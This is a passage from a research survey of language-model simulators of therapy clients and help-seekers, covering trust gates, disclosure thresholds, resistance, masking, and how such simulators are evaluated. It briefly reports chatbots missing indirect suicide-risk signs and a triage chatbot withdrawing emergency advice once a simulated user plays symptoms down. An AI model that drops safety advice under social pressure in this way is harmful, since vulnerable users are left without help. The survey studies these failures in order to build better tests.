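The patient in *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity* has a running score instead of occasional yes-or-no checks. The system, called the Adaptive Virtual Patient, gives trainee therapists practice, so the trainee takes the supporter's part. After each of the trainee's messages, a language model gives 0 to 2 points for each of four skills: interpretation $i$ (showing an understanding of the patient's experience), emotional reaction $e$ (warmth or concern), reflection $r$ (restating or building on what the patient said) and exploration $x$ (inviting the patient to say more). The score $D_t$ is then

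$$D_t = 0.2 \sum_{\tau \le t} \left(0.15 + i_\tau + e_\tau + r_\tau + 3x_\tau + \varepsilon_\tau\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a little random noise. Below 4.5 the patient is guarded, from 4.5 she shares personal matters, and from 10 she shares the most sensitive ones. The prompt contains only the topics for her current level. Sam, a teacher with chronic stress, can say at first that work is stressful. Only at the highest level does her prompt mention a relative's suicide and her own dark thoughts.

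A message with no skill adds 0.03, so it would take 150 of them to get Sam past the first threshold. If a trainee asks an excellent open question every time but shows no empathy, each message adds $0.2 \times (0.15 + 6) = 1.23$. That takes Sam past 4.5 on the fourth turn and past 10 on the ninth, when Sam would talk about the suicide. The designers acknowledge that repeating one skill can keep advancing the score. Because the score never decays, an insult on the tenth turn would not lower it.

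Twenty clinicians and trainees held 80 conversations, 1,033 turns in all, with gated and ungated versions of Sam and of Alex, a talkative woman grieving for her brother. On a scale from 1 (guarded) to 3 (sensitive), the gated patients' disclosure rose from about 1.0 to 2.0 four fifths of the way through the session. The ungated patients' disclosure started at about 1.7 and stayed there.

The gated patients' replies matched the level of openness in the simulator's state in 65% of turns, compared with 31% for the ungated patients. The 31% is a weak baseline because the ungated patients had no gate to follow. About a third of the gated patients' replies were more or less open than they should have been, according to GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote the replies and scored the trainees.

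The clinicians did not always notice the gate's effect. They rated the gated version of Sam slightly less adaptive than the ungated one (2.70 against 3.20 out of 5), although the difference could be due to chance. A seeker who opens up slowly can seem unresponsive for the first ten turns.

### A threshold for each secret

Sam has a single score, so everything on a given level opens up at once. Simulating the military clients described earlier, who talked about all their troubles except suicide, would require separate thresholds for different topics. PatientAct, by Sabour and colleagues, provides them.

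Its profiles follow a standard clinical scheme that covers the present problem, what triggered it, what made the person vulnerable, what keeps the problem going and what protects the person. A relational part records what the client wants from other people, how the client expects them to react, and what the client does as a result. Sofia, one of the published clients, wants the therapist to take her pain seriously but expects to come across as dramatic, so she tells only part of her story and watches for signs of misunderstanding.

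Some details about the seeker are always in the prompt. GPT-5.4 splits the rest into separate items, each with a trust threshold from 1.0 to 4.0, a few topics that make it relevant, and a flag for whether the seeker becomes uncomfortable when the conversation gets close to it. For example, bad sleep gets a low threshold and a childhood humiliation gets a high one.

Trust starts at 2.5. After each exchange, a language model raises or lowers it by 0.25 or 0.5, or leaves it unchanged. Trust should rise when the supporter respects a change of subject or accurately names something the client has not said. It should fall when the supporter pushes, offers an uninvited new perspective or sounds scripted. An ordinary empathic reply leaves trust unchanged, whereas the Adaptive Virtual Patient gives points for every empathic reply. The change also depends on the client's attachment style. For example,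 an anxious client loses trust at any hint of rejection.

If a topic touches a flagged item that the client is not ready to share, the simulator usually makes him resist. It draws on a taxonomy that sorts resistance by quantity (saying very little), content (switching topics or staying with surface facts) and style (becoming defensive or hostile).

An invented conversation with the man with the lease illustrates how these rules might work. His prompt always says that his partner has moved out and that he needs to sort out the lease. Three other items are gated: he sleeps badly (threshold 2.0), he cries in the car before work (3.0), and he believes that he drives people away (3.5).

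| Turn | What the supporter does | Trust before and after | Open to him | Blocked | What he writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains the lease, then asks how he has been since the move | 2.5, 2.5 | Bad sleep | Crying | "Not sleeping much. Anyway, do we both have to sign?" |
| 2 | Answers, and says they can stick to the lease if he prefers | 2.5, 3.0 | Nothing new | Nothing relevant | "Thanks. I've written the text about it four times and not sent it." |
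| 3 | Wonders whether the mornings are the hard part | 3.0, 3.5 | Crying | Belief that he drives people away | "Yeah. I sit in the car and cry, and then I go in." |

On the first turn, the question touches a blocked item, so the simulator has him resist by turning to practical facts. The supporter lets him, which raises trust enough to open the item by the third turn. If the supporter had told him on the second turn that he was avoiding the question, trust might have dropped to 2.0, and the same remark about mornings would not have led him to open up.

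The seeker's felt distress could be 4 out of 5 the whole time, while he sounds like a 2 at first and a 4 by the end. PatientAct tracks his trust and his reaction to the last message, but not how distressed he feels overall or how distressed he sounds.

Sabour and colleagues ran 15-turn conversations with PatientAct, with versions of it that each lacked one component, and with older simulators such as Patient-ψ, which has a fixed profile in its prompt. People with a background in psychology rated a sample of the conversations from 1 to 5, with three raters per conversation, without knowing which simulator had produced each one. GPT-5.4, used as a judge model, rated all the conversations.

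| Simulator | Pace of disclosure, people | Pace of disclosure, judge | Resistance, people | Resistance, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatientAct | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.82 | 3.25 |
| Without trust thresholds | 3.22 | 4.33 | 2.88 | 2.95 |
| With the whole profile in the prompt | 3.40 | 4.38 | 2.78 | 2.67 |
| Without the reaction and behaviour steps | 3.75 | 4.75 | 2.98 | 3.45 |
| Patient-ψ | 3.65 | 4.60 | 3.02 | 2.98 |

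Human raters scored the pace of disclosure almost a full point lower when the thresholds were removed, which is the best evidence that a gate makes a seeker more lifelike. The judge model's scores barely changed, and it rated the version without the reaction and behaviour steps above the complete system. Its scores correlated with people's at only 0.09 to 0.37 across the five qualities rated. A developer who tuned a gate using a judge model's ratings of naturalness could easily make it worse.

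The supporter in these tests was unusually likely to gain the client's trust. Its instructions were to follow the client's lead, respect any change of subject and never push, which is close to a list of what raises trust in PatientAct. So we can learn little from the ratings about how the client behaves when a supporter keeps making mistakes.

The design has two further weaknesses. Three very good exchanges can produce the rise of 1.5 needed to open the deepest item, while the clinicians who work with military clients described waiting three to five *sessions*. The part of the profile that is always in the prompt can also contain the things people hide. Sofia's summary of why she came mentions crying spells and thoughts about death, so no threshold keeps them hidden.

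In *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026) simulate a patient who can reveal a secret only when the patient's trust has reached a threshold and the conversation has met a condition specific to that secret. Trust rises when the psychiatrist is considerate, stays the same when they are neutral and falls when they are dismissive. Until both conditions are met, the model that writes the patient's words never sees the secret. The simulator also removes the secret before another model updates the patient's memory of the consultation, so that it can't leak through that memory.

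A separate controller sets the patient's behaviour. It picks one of seven feelings, four attitudes to the psychiatrist, eight kinds of reply and three strengths, which gives 672 combinations, and it learns from ratings of earlier replies which combinations suit the situation. Because the feeling and the kind of reply are separate choices, the controller could pair despair with a breezy answer, but whether it does would depend on which replies are rated highly.

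The project is still in progress, and Mohta and colleagues have not yet reported results. After the consultation, a language model assesses the trainee without seeing any facts that stayed hidden, because the simulator removes them first. This may limit the project's use as a test. The model can detect that a trainee never asked about suicide, but if the trainee asked and accepted a vague answer, it cannot detect that they missed a suicide plan.

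### Hidden links between thoughts and feelings

SimAI, the simulator by Li and colleagues, instead hides some of the causal links between a patient's experiences. It represents the patient as a network of events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations, with arrows showing which ones trigger or worsen others. At the start of a conversation, 1% to 16% of the arrows count as hidden, which is often only one or two because training discourages networks of more than ten arrows. Clinicians decided which kinds of arrows tend to go unrecognised or unreported by patients with each disorder. For anxiety, one kind runs from a thought to the behaviour it causes.

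A patient might therefore say that she is afraid and that she has stopped travelling, but not connect the two until the supporter asks a question that links them. This portrays self-opacity well. But she still knows she is afraid and misses only the connection, so she can sound as distressed as she is.

The model that plays the patient receives the complete network, with a note on each hidden arrow that it is initially subconscious and may emerge. SimAI has no trust level and no rule for when an arrow opens, so this depends on how the model interprets the conversation. A warm supporter and a cold one who mention the same topic could trigger the same arrow.

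The training may also discourage hiding. Li and colleagues had a second model reconstruct the network from each finished conversation, and they trained the patient to prefer conversations that made the target arrows easy to recover. This rewards the patient for revealing hidden arrows if they count as targets, and otherwise penalises it for revealing them, even after a supporter has asked the right question. The role-play prompt also requires every answer to move from an event to its interpretation, then to a feeling and what the patient did about it, though few people in distress answer in such an orderly way.

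Thirty mental health professionals and trainees nevertheless gave SimAI 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity after 15-minute interviews, the highest score of four simulators. One praised its short, exhausted answers, such as "Numb" and "Not sure". SimAI scored 3.63 for how much it challenged the interviewer, below the best rival's 3.90. The study compared whole systems, so it can't show whether hiding the arrows contributed to these ratings.

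### Do the gates match people?

The designs differ on three points that matter for a lifelike seeker.

| Design | Can the speaking model see what is hidden? | Does each secret have its own condition? | Can trust fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA-Bench | Yes | No | No trust stored |
| MindVoyager | No | No, one count and one switch | No |
| Adaptive Virtual Patient | No | No, three levels | No |
| PatientAct | No | Yes | Yes |
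| State-aware virtual patient | No | Yes | Yes |
| SimAI | Yes | No explicit conditions | No trust stored |

Some evidence from real counselling supports letting a simulated seeker's trust fall as well as rise. Sabour and colleagues cite an annotation study of 212 sessions in which gains in trust were frequent but small, and losses were rarer but larger. They say they adopted this pattern, but their step sizes are the same in both directions, so any asymmetry has to come from the model that chooses the steps.

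*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of what makes clients open up. It covers 119,233 client utterances from 1,573 recorded therapy sessions with 37 clients. GPT-4o-mini rated how personal each utterance was, on a three-level scale, and how much empathy and exploration the therapist had shown just before it. Its disclosure ratings agreed well with those of trained students.

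Clients disclosed more after both empathy and exploration. When a therapist's empathy was one standard deviation higher, the client's next utterance was on average 0.086 standard deviations more personal, and the figure for exploration was the same. This matches the direction of the gates, but the association is tiny. On its own, each behaviour would account for about $0.086^2 \approx 0.7\%$ of the variation in disclosure, whereas in the Adaptive Virtual Patient the therapist's skill accounts for nearly all of it.

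That simulator takes its weights from this analysis. Chen and colleagues averaged interpretation, reaction and reflection into one measure of empathy, so a weight of 1 for each of those skills and 3 for exploration gives empathy and exploration about the same influence, in line with their equal coefficients. The analysis doesn't supply the multiplier of 0.2 or the thresholds of 4.5 and 10, which determine how fast the patient opens up. The designers set the multiplier to give sessions a suitable pace, so the speed has no empirical basis.

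Disclosure was not associated with the quality of the relationship in the previous session ($\beta = -0.003$, 95% CI −0.017 to 0.012) or with the number of sessions the client had already had. These results are awkward for all trust gates, because both factors should have mattered if trust accumulates and makes people more open.

The idea is still worth keeping for several reasons. The model rated rapport from transcripts, and an observer's view of a therapeutic relationship often differs from the client's. The analysis also did not test trust that builds within a single session, which is what these simulators represent. Most importantly, it averages over every kind of remark, and trust could have a large effect on whether someone mentions a suicide attempt even if it has none on whether he mentions a bad week at work. The clients in Baumann and Hill's study who had told a secret did give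 trust as a reason. On this reading, thresholds belong on a few sensitive items, as in PatientAct, and a general level of openness that rises with trust is harder to defend.

Even the small effects of empathy and exploration may not be causal. The analysis did not control for what the client had just said, and a client in the middle of a painful story is likely both to receive an empathic reply and to continue the story. Transcripts like these also can't be used to set the thresholds, because they contain only what people said, and an impersonal remark may come from someone who is holding back or from someone with nothing to tell.

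The same analysis does support one feature of the invented conversation, that the man sounds worse as he opens up. Clients expressed more sadness, fear, anxiety and depression ($\beta = 0.118$) and less enjoyment after more empathic replies.

### A closed gate is not a mask

A closed gate makes the seeker withhold information, which is one of the three forms of masking. It does not produce the other two, in which he would say something false by minimising his distress or pretending that he has improved.

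Even when these seekers withhold something, the withholding tends to be visible. The guarded Sam has instructions to give minimal answers and stay "vague but polite". A PatientAct client who reaches a sensitive topic asks, "Maybe we don't have to go into that right now?", so the supporter knows the client is avoiding something. A supporter can do well with such seekers by being patient and respecting the boundary, without ever having to judge whether a cheerful answer is true.

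PatientAct comes closest to masking, because two of its seven forms of resistance involve saying something misleading. A defensive client may deny a problem, and one who shows "compliance without engagement" agrees with everything without meaning it. The simulator's label for that turn would at least record that the agreement was insincere. But agreeing with a suggestion is different from claiming to feel better, and PatientAct doesn't represent the client's felt distress, so such a claim couldn't be checked against it.

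A seeker may become more likely to feign improvement as trust grows, which is the opposite of what a trust gate assumes. Clients who lied about their therapy often did so out of politeness, and a seeker who likes a kind supporter could be more tempted to tell that sort of lie. As his trust grows, he might admit that he cries before work but also say that talking about it has helped when it hasn't.

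Gated seekers also need the right scoring method. A judge model that rates how distressed Sam sounds would again favour a supporter who never earned her trust. Counting what the seeker revealed, as MindVoyager does, avoids this mistake but rewards disclosure whether or not it brings relief.

To simulate a seeker who hides distress rather than just withholding it, a simulator would need a second entry for each closed item, giving what the seeker says in its place. Until the man trusts the supporter enough to mention crying in the car, he might say that he's doing all right and that the mornings are the easy part.

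## Simulated seekers that deny, minimise or cannot name their distress

A few simulators can make a seeker give a false answer on purpose, but their developers built most of them for psychiatric interviews.

### A patient with something to hide

Zhang and colleagues had noted that simulated patients are usually truthful. They built MentalAED to simulate a psychiatric intake interview, in which a clinician asks a new patient about symptoms and uses standard rating scales to judge what is wrong and how serious it is.

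The patients' profiles come from DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews about psychological distress that includes each person's score on a depression questionnaire. A language model extracts the person's circumstances, symptoms and way of speaking from each interview. Zhang and colleagues had no scores for anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), so the severity they treat as true for those conditions is the model's estimate.

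Each patient then gets an honesty state, which can be concealment, exaggeration or frankness. It varies by topic, so a patient might describe bad sleep frankly but deny being depressed. For concealment, the team drew six habits from the psychiatric literature:

- playing symptoms down
- denying a problem while letting fragments of it slip out
- staying vague about when, how often and why
- talking up strengths and how well life is going
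- answering questions about suicide or self-harm with a quick, flat no
- explaining everything as stress or tiredness

Two models produce each of the patient's answers. A reasoning model reads the interviewer's message $u_t$ and updates the patient's trust and stress, each between 0 and 1:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + \lambda\,\psi(u_t).$$

Here $S_t$ holds the patient's trust and stress, $\psi$ converts the message into a change in each, and $\lambda$ sets how sensitive the patient is. Empathy raises trust, and pressure raises stress. The patient becomes evasive or irritable if stress passes 0.7 and starts to disclose if trust passes 0.6.

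The reasoning model then writes an instruction for the second model, which turns it into everyday speech. In one example, a question about suicide frightens the patient and stress reaches 0.82. The reasoning model tells the second model to deflect, admit only to sleep problems and deny depression. This patient lies about the depression, whereas a trust gate would only have kept it out of the conversation.

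MentalAED does not track felt distress, however. The profile fixes how ill the patient is, whatever the interviewer does. That suits diagnosis, but an emotional support test needs distress that the supporter can relieve. It is also unclear how far a patient can move towards telling the truth. One published prompt lets the patient disclose more as trust develops, while another requires the patient's intent to stay the same throughout the interview.

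### An interviewer that keeps a suspicion score

MentalAED's interviewer also has a reasoning model, which compares each answer with the patient's history and body language and updates a suspicion score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the interviewer asks a follow-up question instead of moving to the next item on the scale. For instance, if the patient denies feeling sad but looks tearful, the interviewer might gently mention the tears.

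The body language appears in the text as stage directions, such as looking away, and becomes more frequent when the patient is stressed. A chatbot that receives only typed messages would not have these cues.

Zhang and colleagues generated 377 interviews, 77 of them with healthy patients. They also paired patients with a simpler interviewer that went through the scales without reasoning about the answers or tracking suspicion.

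| Result | Without reasoning and suspicion tracking | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 79.9% | 86.8% |
| Correct severity | 50.3% | 76.2% |
| Patient's trust at the end | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The large gain in severity makes sense because concealment and exaggeration distort severity most. But the full interviewer also chose its questions more flexibly and won more trust, so suspicion tracking may account for only part of the gain.

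The overall accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy reported for each category, which averages about 69% for diagnosis and 67% for severity across all patients. Zhang and colleagues may have calculated overall accuracy in some other way. The full interviewer graded only two of eight severe cases correctly and recognised only 16 of 39 healthy patients as healthy. The team defend the result for healthy patients as sensible caution in screening. In emotional support, the same caution would mean disbelieving many people who really are fine.

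The team also asked people with a background in psychology or psychiatry to rate short excerpts for dishonesty, from 1 (fully honest) to 5 (highly suspicious). These ratings correlated only weakly with the interviewer's suspicion score ($r = 0.291$, $p = 0.055$). The team then grouped the excerpts into reliable (rated 1 or 2) and unreliable (rated 3 to 5). With this grouping, the agreement looked excellent, with an AUC of 0.945. This means that a randomly chosen unreliable excerpt has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen reliable one about 94.5% of the time.

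It is hard to get both results unless nearly all the excerpts fell on the same side of the split, in which case the AUC depends on very few of them. The team do not report the split. Both figures also only compare people's suspicion with the interviewer's, so neither shows whether either was right about what the patient was hiding.

A high suspicion score may do little for the patient, as one published interview shows. A touring performer says that life is good and that the appointment was a worried mother's idea. Over 32 rounds, the performer mentions broken sleep, foggy thinking, days when everything feels flat and a racing heart after taking drugs, but attributes it all to the lifestyle. By round 17, the suspicion score is 0.88. The interviewer still calls the performer's attitude healthy, moves through the remaining questions and closes by praising "a good handle on the tradeoffs".

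That could still count as a success in an intake interview, where the task is to detect how ill the patient is and the score goes into the final report. But a supporter's task is to comfort the seeker, and if it suspects the truth but ends the conversation anyway, the seeker is no better off than if it had noticed nothing.

### When the question threatens stigma

A seeker may also hide something only because of how the supporter asks about it. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated users who do this in *Breaking the Stigma! Unobtrusively Probe Symptoms in Depression Disorder Diagnosis Dialogue*. GPT-4 played two versions of each user with the same profile, but one version also held stigmatising beliefs, such as that employers turn away people with depression. They prompted this version to be secretive, or refuse to answer, whenever a question seemed likely to cause stigma.

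When GPT-4 asked one such user about thoughts of self-harm or suicide, the user replied, "I would rather not talk about that." The team's own system, which uses indirect questions, asked whether things had ever felt a bit too much or whether the user had thought about giving up. The user then admitted to sometimes wanting to give up.

With ordinary simulated users, GPT-4 gathered enough information for a diagnosis every time. With simulated users who feared stigma, it did so in 38.6% of conversations, while the indirect system did so in 59.9%. The wording of a question can therefore greatly affect how much this simulator discloses. But GPT-4 also determined which questions sounded stigmatising, so the same wording might not work on real people.

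Indirect questions can also make distress easier to hide. A seeker who is masking could simply agree with one of the team's examples, "Looking ahead, the future is bright, wouldn't you say?" Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in their safety rubric in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They expect at least one clear, direct question when a user may be suicidal, and they treat questions that invite a "no" as potentially harmful.

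Cao and colleagues checked the simulated users' stigma with a nine-question scale scored from 9 to 45. Users whose prompts included stigmatising beliefs averaged 31.29, and the others averaged 11.80. This confirms that the model adopted the beliefs in its prompt, but not that real people with those beliefs behave as it does.

A test of masking could also use this kind of questionnaire to collect a private rating of distress. The simulated users are guarded in conversation but answer the questionnaire frankly. Its questions included a promise of confidentiality, and the prompt told users to give a clear choice whenever they saw a five-point scale.

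Fear of stigma mostly leads these users to refuse openly, however, which at least warns the supporter that they are holding something back.

### Clients who agree without meaning it

Some clients hide their resistance by agreeing insincerely. *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "compliant resistance". These clients cooperate on the surface but give vague answers and play down their emotions, typically because they fear conflict or rejection. The paper's simulator, ResistClient, learned this and four other, more open kinds of resistance from 1,761 Chinese counselling sessions that DeepSeek-V3.2 had partly rewritten.

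Compliant resistance was the most common kind, with 1,277 of about 3,350 examples. Liu and colleagues think this fits the value that Chinese clients place on harmony. But DeepSeek chose where to add each kind, so the count is weak evidence about real clients.

DeepSeek also had trouble labelling it, often mistaking real cooperation for compliant resistance. Across all reaction types, its labels agreed only moderately with those of four counsellors ($\kappa = 0.58$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement rose to 0.72 after the team improved the instructions and limited compliant resistance to cases where the client's apparent cooperation gets in the way of what the counsellor is trying to explore. A judge model would have the same trouble telling whether a seeker's "thanks, that helped" is sincere.

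Before each reply, ResistClient reasons about the client's profile, the client's current state of mind and which reaction to show. Its training rewards replies that match the chosen reaction, so a polite "yes, that makes sense" scores well if the client has decided to agree insincerely. The consistency check in *RLVER* might mark the same reply down. A simulator of seekers who hide their distress needs a check like ResistClient's, which compares the words with what the seeker has decided to say.

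In full sessions, human raters gave ResistClient 2.39 out of 3 for realism, compared with 2.01 for the best of three older simulators. Liu and colleagues then used ResistClient to test eight chatbots. Raters judged how well each chatbot handled resistance, how far it drifted from useful counselling and how much progress it made afterwards. The simulator had no score for how distressed the client felt, so a client who agreed politely but felt no better would be detected only if a rater noticed.

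### Clients who cannot name what they feel

A simulated seeker who cannot name his distress needs a different design from one who hides it, because he isn't lying. The main risk is that he recites his profile's explanation of it. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes a simulator for psychiatric assessment. One of its design goals is that simulated patients should not present information only a clinician would have as their own knowledge.

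Xiao and colleagues take this furthest in Pandora, which plans what the client understands separately from how the client would say it.

**Updating the client's state.** A set of rules checks whether the therapist clarified, asked or reflected a feeling, and whether the therapist missed a chance to do so. The result changes 12 variables, including distress, trust, readiness to disclose and how clearly the client sees the problem. A remark that invalidates the client's feelings has ten times the weight of a practical exchange. Trust moves slowly:

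$$T_t = 0.75\,T_{t-1} + 0.25\,\hat{T}_t,$$

where $\hat{T}_t$ is the level that the latest exchange would suggest by itself. On a scale of 0 to 100, a client at 40 whose therapist says something worth 80 would rise only to 50, before some smaller adjustments.

Pandora next sets what the situation means to the client and how the client would currently explain it. Early on, the explanation may cover only immediate circumstances. Later it may include a tentative idea about a relationship, and eventually a link to an underlying belief.

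Pandora chooses the topic, the client's attitude (such as confused, hesitant or open) and the purpose of the reply. An expression planner then sets the reply's length, certainty, emotional openness and hedging, based on the original client's speech habits. For example, a client worried about a supervisor who has not answered a message says, "Maybe he's upset with me, or I said something wrong," rather than explaining a lifelong fear of being judged.

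A self-opaque version of the man whose partner moved out might first say that he's tired because the flat is noisy. After a few good questions, he might notice that he sleeps worst on nights when he has been packing his partner's things, but he wouldn't call it grief until much later.

Xiao and colleagues tested Pandora on 115 cases, 97 in Chinese and 18 in English. For 45 of the cases, they showed four raters several versions of the same disclosure and asked whether each sounded AI-generated.

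| Source of the words | Judged AI-like |
|---|---|
| Original dialogue | 4.4% |
| Pandora | 7.2% |
| Pandora without the expression planner | 35.6% |
| Five other simulators | 43.3–67.2% |

The differences are large, and the planner clearly makes the wording more natural. But all four raters were co-authors, the team could not confirm that they stayed unaware of which system wrote each utterance, and they saw each utterance without the rest of the conversation. The planner also combines the client's verbal habits with adjustments to the current exchange, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

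A simulated client can also sound human without being self-opaque. The order in which clients revealed things offers some evidence on whether they were. On average, about 88% of the simpler disclosures that a deeper one depended on came before it, compared with at most 42% for the other simulators. However, the model that writes the client's words had the full list of facts, and as the conversation went on, a controller steered clients towards any required facts they had not yet mentioned. A client might therefore reveal something painful because time was running out, whatever the therapist had done.

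The distress variable may be the most useful part of Pandora for testing emotional support. Pandora's rules update it from the therapist's behaviour, the client's memories and the previous state, so saying "I'm just tired" does not lower a client's distress. A questionnaire could not replace this variable, because a seeker who cannot recognise their own distress could honestly report that nothing is wrong. Progress could also begin with the seeker seeing the problem more clearly, before their distress falls.

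### What existing tests include

No published test of emotional support appears to include a seeker who falsely says he feels better while the test tracks how he really feels, though several come close.

Yang and colleagues' difficult seekers withhold and resist but do not pretend to feel better. In EmoHarbor, Ye and colleagues score the effect on the seeker's private state, but do not tell seekers to hide that state. Weilnhammer and colleagues simulate six kinds of user, one of which tries to trivialise symptoms, but they test for unsafe replies rather than relief.

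*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates teenagers in 106 scenarios written by clinicians. When a chatbot asks about something the teenager has not yet shared, the test copies the conversation and continues it in up to four versions, in which the teenager answers plainly, shares only some details, hints at the truth or denies it outright. Everything before the answer is identical, so any later difference between versions must come from that answer or from chance.

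In conversations with indirect signs of suicide risk, the 18 chatbots failed to respond properly to them 52% of the time. A prompt telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager made no difference. Mock and colleagues score safety but not whether the teenager feels better.

In an example from *SIM-UT* (2026), which tests medical triage chatbots, the chatbot correctly tells a simulated user to seek emergency care. The user then plays the symptom down without adding any new medical information, and the chatbot immediately withdraws its advice. A supporter could make the same mistake with a seeker who dismisses their distress as just a bad night.

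### Building a seeker who pretends to feel better

Most of the parts for such a seeker already exist, and the design below combines them. It uses the earlier 0–100 scale, where expressed distress equals felt distress minus masking. Nobody has tested this design, and its numbers are placeholders.

**A felt state that reassurance alone does not lower.** After each message from the supporter, the simulator updates felt distress $d$ before it writes the seeker's answer:

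$$d_{t+1} = d_t - r_t.$$

The relief $r_t$ depends on what the supporter did. General reassurance might give 2 points of relief the first time and none after that, while a reply that deals with what is actually hurting the seeker might give 8. Each of the seeker's false statements should also have a private label marking it as false, so that it does not mislead the model that sets $r_t$.

The seeker's profile includes one motive for saying "I'm better", such as politeness, tiredness or fear of the consequences of honesty, and an event that prompts him to say it. A polite seeker might say it after a second round of encouragement makes him feel he ought to be cheering up.

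The simulator chooses a false cover story and checks the reply against it. In some conversations, it also adds a small verbal clue to the distress, modelled on the denials in MentalAED that let fragments slip out. Other conversations should contain no clue, because real seekers do not always give one.

The condition under which a simulated seeker admits the truth should match the seeker's motive for hiding it. A polite seeker needs permission to say that the conversation hasn't helped. One who fears being sent to hospital needs to know what would happen if he were honest, and one who fears stigma may need a differently worded question.

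In **a later check-in**, felt distress carries over to a second conversation the next day, along with a private rating. This tests whether the relief lasted and whether the supporter remembers to ask. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) uses a similar idea within one conversation. A scripted user discloses suicidal thoughts, turns down a referral for help, and then sends ten lines about medieval history whatever the chatbot replies, which gives the chatbot ten chances to return to the disclosure.

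EmoHarbor could probably simulate this seeker, since it already separates private thoughts from speech, but its instruction against cooperative and performative expressions would have to be removed.

The table below is an illustration, not simulator output. The man whose partner moved out is polite and doesn't want to be a burden. The fourth turn has two versions, which differ only in how the supporter responds to his claim that he feels better.

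| Turn | What the supporter does | Felt | Masked | Expressed | What he writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what has been hardest since the move | 70 | 0 | 70 | "The mornings. I cry in the car before I go in." |
| 2 | Tells him he is strong and that it will get easier | 68 | 10 | 58 | "Yeah, I suppose so." |
| 3 | Lists reasons to be hopeful | 68 | 43 | 25 | "Thanks, that's really helped. I feel a lot better. I should try to get an hour's sleep before work." |
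| 4, version A | Says it is glad and wishes him good night | 68 | 43 | 25 | "Thanks again. Bye." |
| 4, version B | Says it's fine if talking only helped a bit, and asks if he has been up all night | 60 | 5 | 55 | "Pretty much. I don't feel that different, to be honest. I just didn't want to go on about it." |
| Next evening, after version A | Asks how the drive to work went | 68 | 18 | 50 | "Not great. I sat in the car park for half an hour." |

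At the second turn he agrees without much conviction. The list at the third turn triggers the polite lie, and the remark about an hour's sleep is the leak. In version B, the supporter picks up the leak and meets his condition by making it easy to say that the conversation hasn't worked. A score based on his words would rank version A higher, because his stated distress ends at 25 there and at 55 in version B. His felt distress is lower in version B, but only by 8 points, because admitting the truth is just the start of getting help.

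The test also needs seekers who mean what they say. At the third turn, the simulator could copy the conversation, as Mock and colleagues do, and give the copy a felt distress of 25, so that the man really feels better and is just going to bed late. He would write the same message as the distressed man. No supporter could tell the two men apart at that point, so a fair score would depend on whether the supporter's next reply works for both. The happier man could answer the question in version B in a few seconds by saying that he stayed up watching a film.

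## Testing whether a masking simulator behaves like a person

In the design described above, general reassurance relieves 2 points of distress, and a reply about what is really hurting relieves 8. These numbers are guesses, so a simulator could apply them perfectly and still behave unlike a person. Any simulator with an inner state has this problem. Checking that its words follow from the state will catch bugs, but it can't show that the state is realistic, because the designer made up the rules for it.

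Li and colleagues rewarded SimAI when a second model could recover the patient's network of thoughts and feelings from the conversation. A simulator would earn just as much reward for clearly acting out an incorrect network, such as one that wrongly had loneliness making a patient more talkative. They acknowledge that neither consistency between the network and the conversation nor good ratings from professionals show that the networks match what drives real patients.

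When a simulated seeker masks distress, it helps to check his words, feelings and timing separately. His messages should sound like a person's, and his felt distress should rise and fall when a person's would. The gap between what he says and what he feels should open when a person would start hiding something and close when a person would stop. A simulator can easily get the words right and the rest wrong, because "Thanks, I feel a lot better" sounds human whether or not it is true.

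### What expert ratings can establish

Expert ratings mostly assess a simulator's wording. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, professionals gave the simulated patients an average of 4.00 for natural, human-like responses, but 3.47 for whether they could pass for real patients.

It is also unclear what the experts are comparing the simulator with. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a safety test for mental health chatbots and reports that clinicians in a small first check found its simulated users highly realistic. The later *VERA-MH* (2026) warns against concluding much from such ratings, because clinicians know talk therapy best and people tend to be more direct with chatbots than with therapists.

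Raters may mark a simulator down for masking. SimAI scored 3.87 out of 5 for staying in role, against 4.47 for the best rival, and Li and colleagues suggest that its more varied behaviour may have looked inconsistent. If a simulated seeker says he is fine and two messages later admits that he cries before work, raters could mistake the masking for a failure to stay in role.

Researchers could test the gap between the simulator's inner state and its messages by showing experts both and asking whether someone who felt that way would say this at this point. But clinicians know only the masking they eventually detected, so they probably expect masking to be easier to spot than it is.

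Automatic comparisons of wording have the same limitation. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026) compares its simulated replies with what real clients said next, in meaning and style. If the client and the simulator both say "I'm fine", their replies match, even if the client was miserable and the simulator's inner state was calm.

### Comparing simulated patients with recorded sessions

Recordings provide a standard that doesn't depend on an expert's memory. *MyMentorLLM* (Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella, 2026) compared the emotional words in 2,100 generated therapy sessions, designed for training therapists, with those in 212 recorded counselling sessions between people. In the generated sessions, language models played the patient, the trainee and a supervisor, and the patients had depression, generalised anxiety or borderline personality disorder.

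For each emotion $e$, a program counts the words in the text associated with it, $n_e$. It then draws the same number of emotional words at random from a dictionary, 300 times, and calculates

$$z_e = \frac{n_e - \mu_e}{\sigma_e},$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the average and standard deviation of the random counts. A value above 1.96 means that the emotion appears more often than chance would explain.

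The team simulated each disorder under seven combinations of model and medium (text, synthesised speech or live speech). Depressed patients expressed significant sadness in all seven. Anxious patients expressed anticipation in all seven and fear in five. Patients with borderline personality disorder expressed fear and sadness in all seven. The simulated therapists echoed these emotions more weakly, as the human therapists did.

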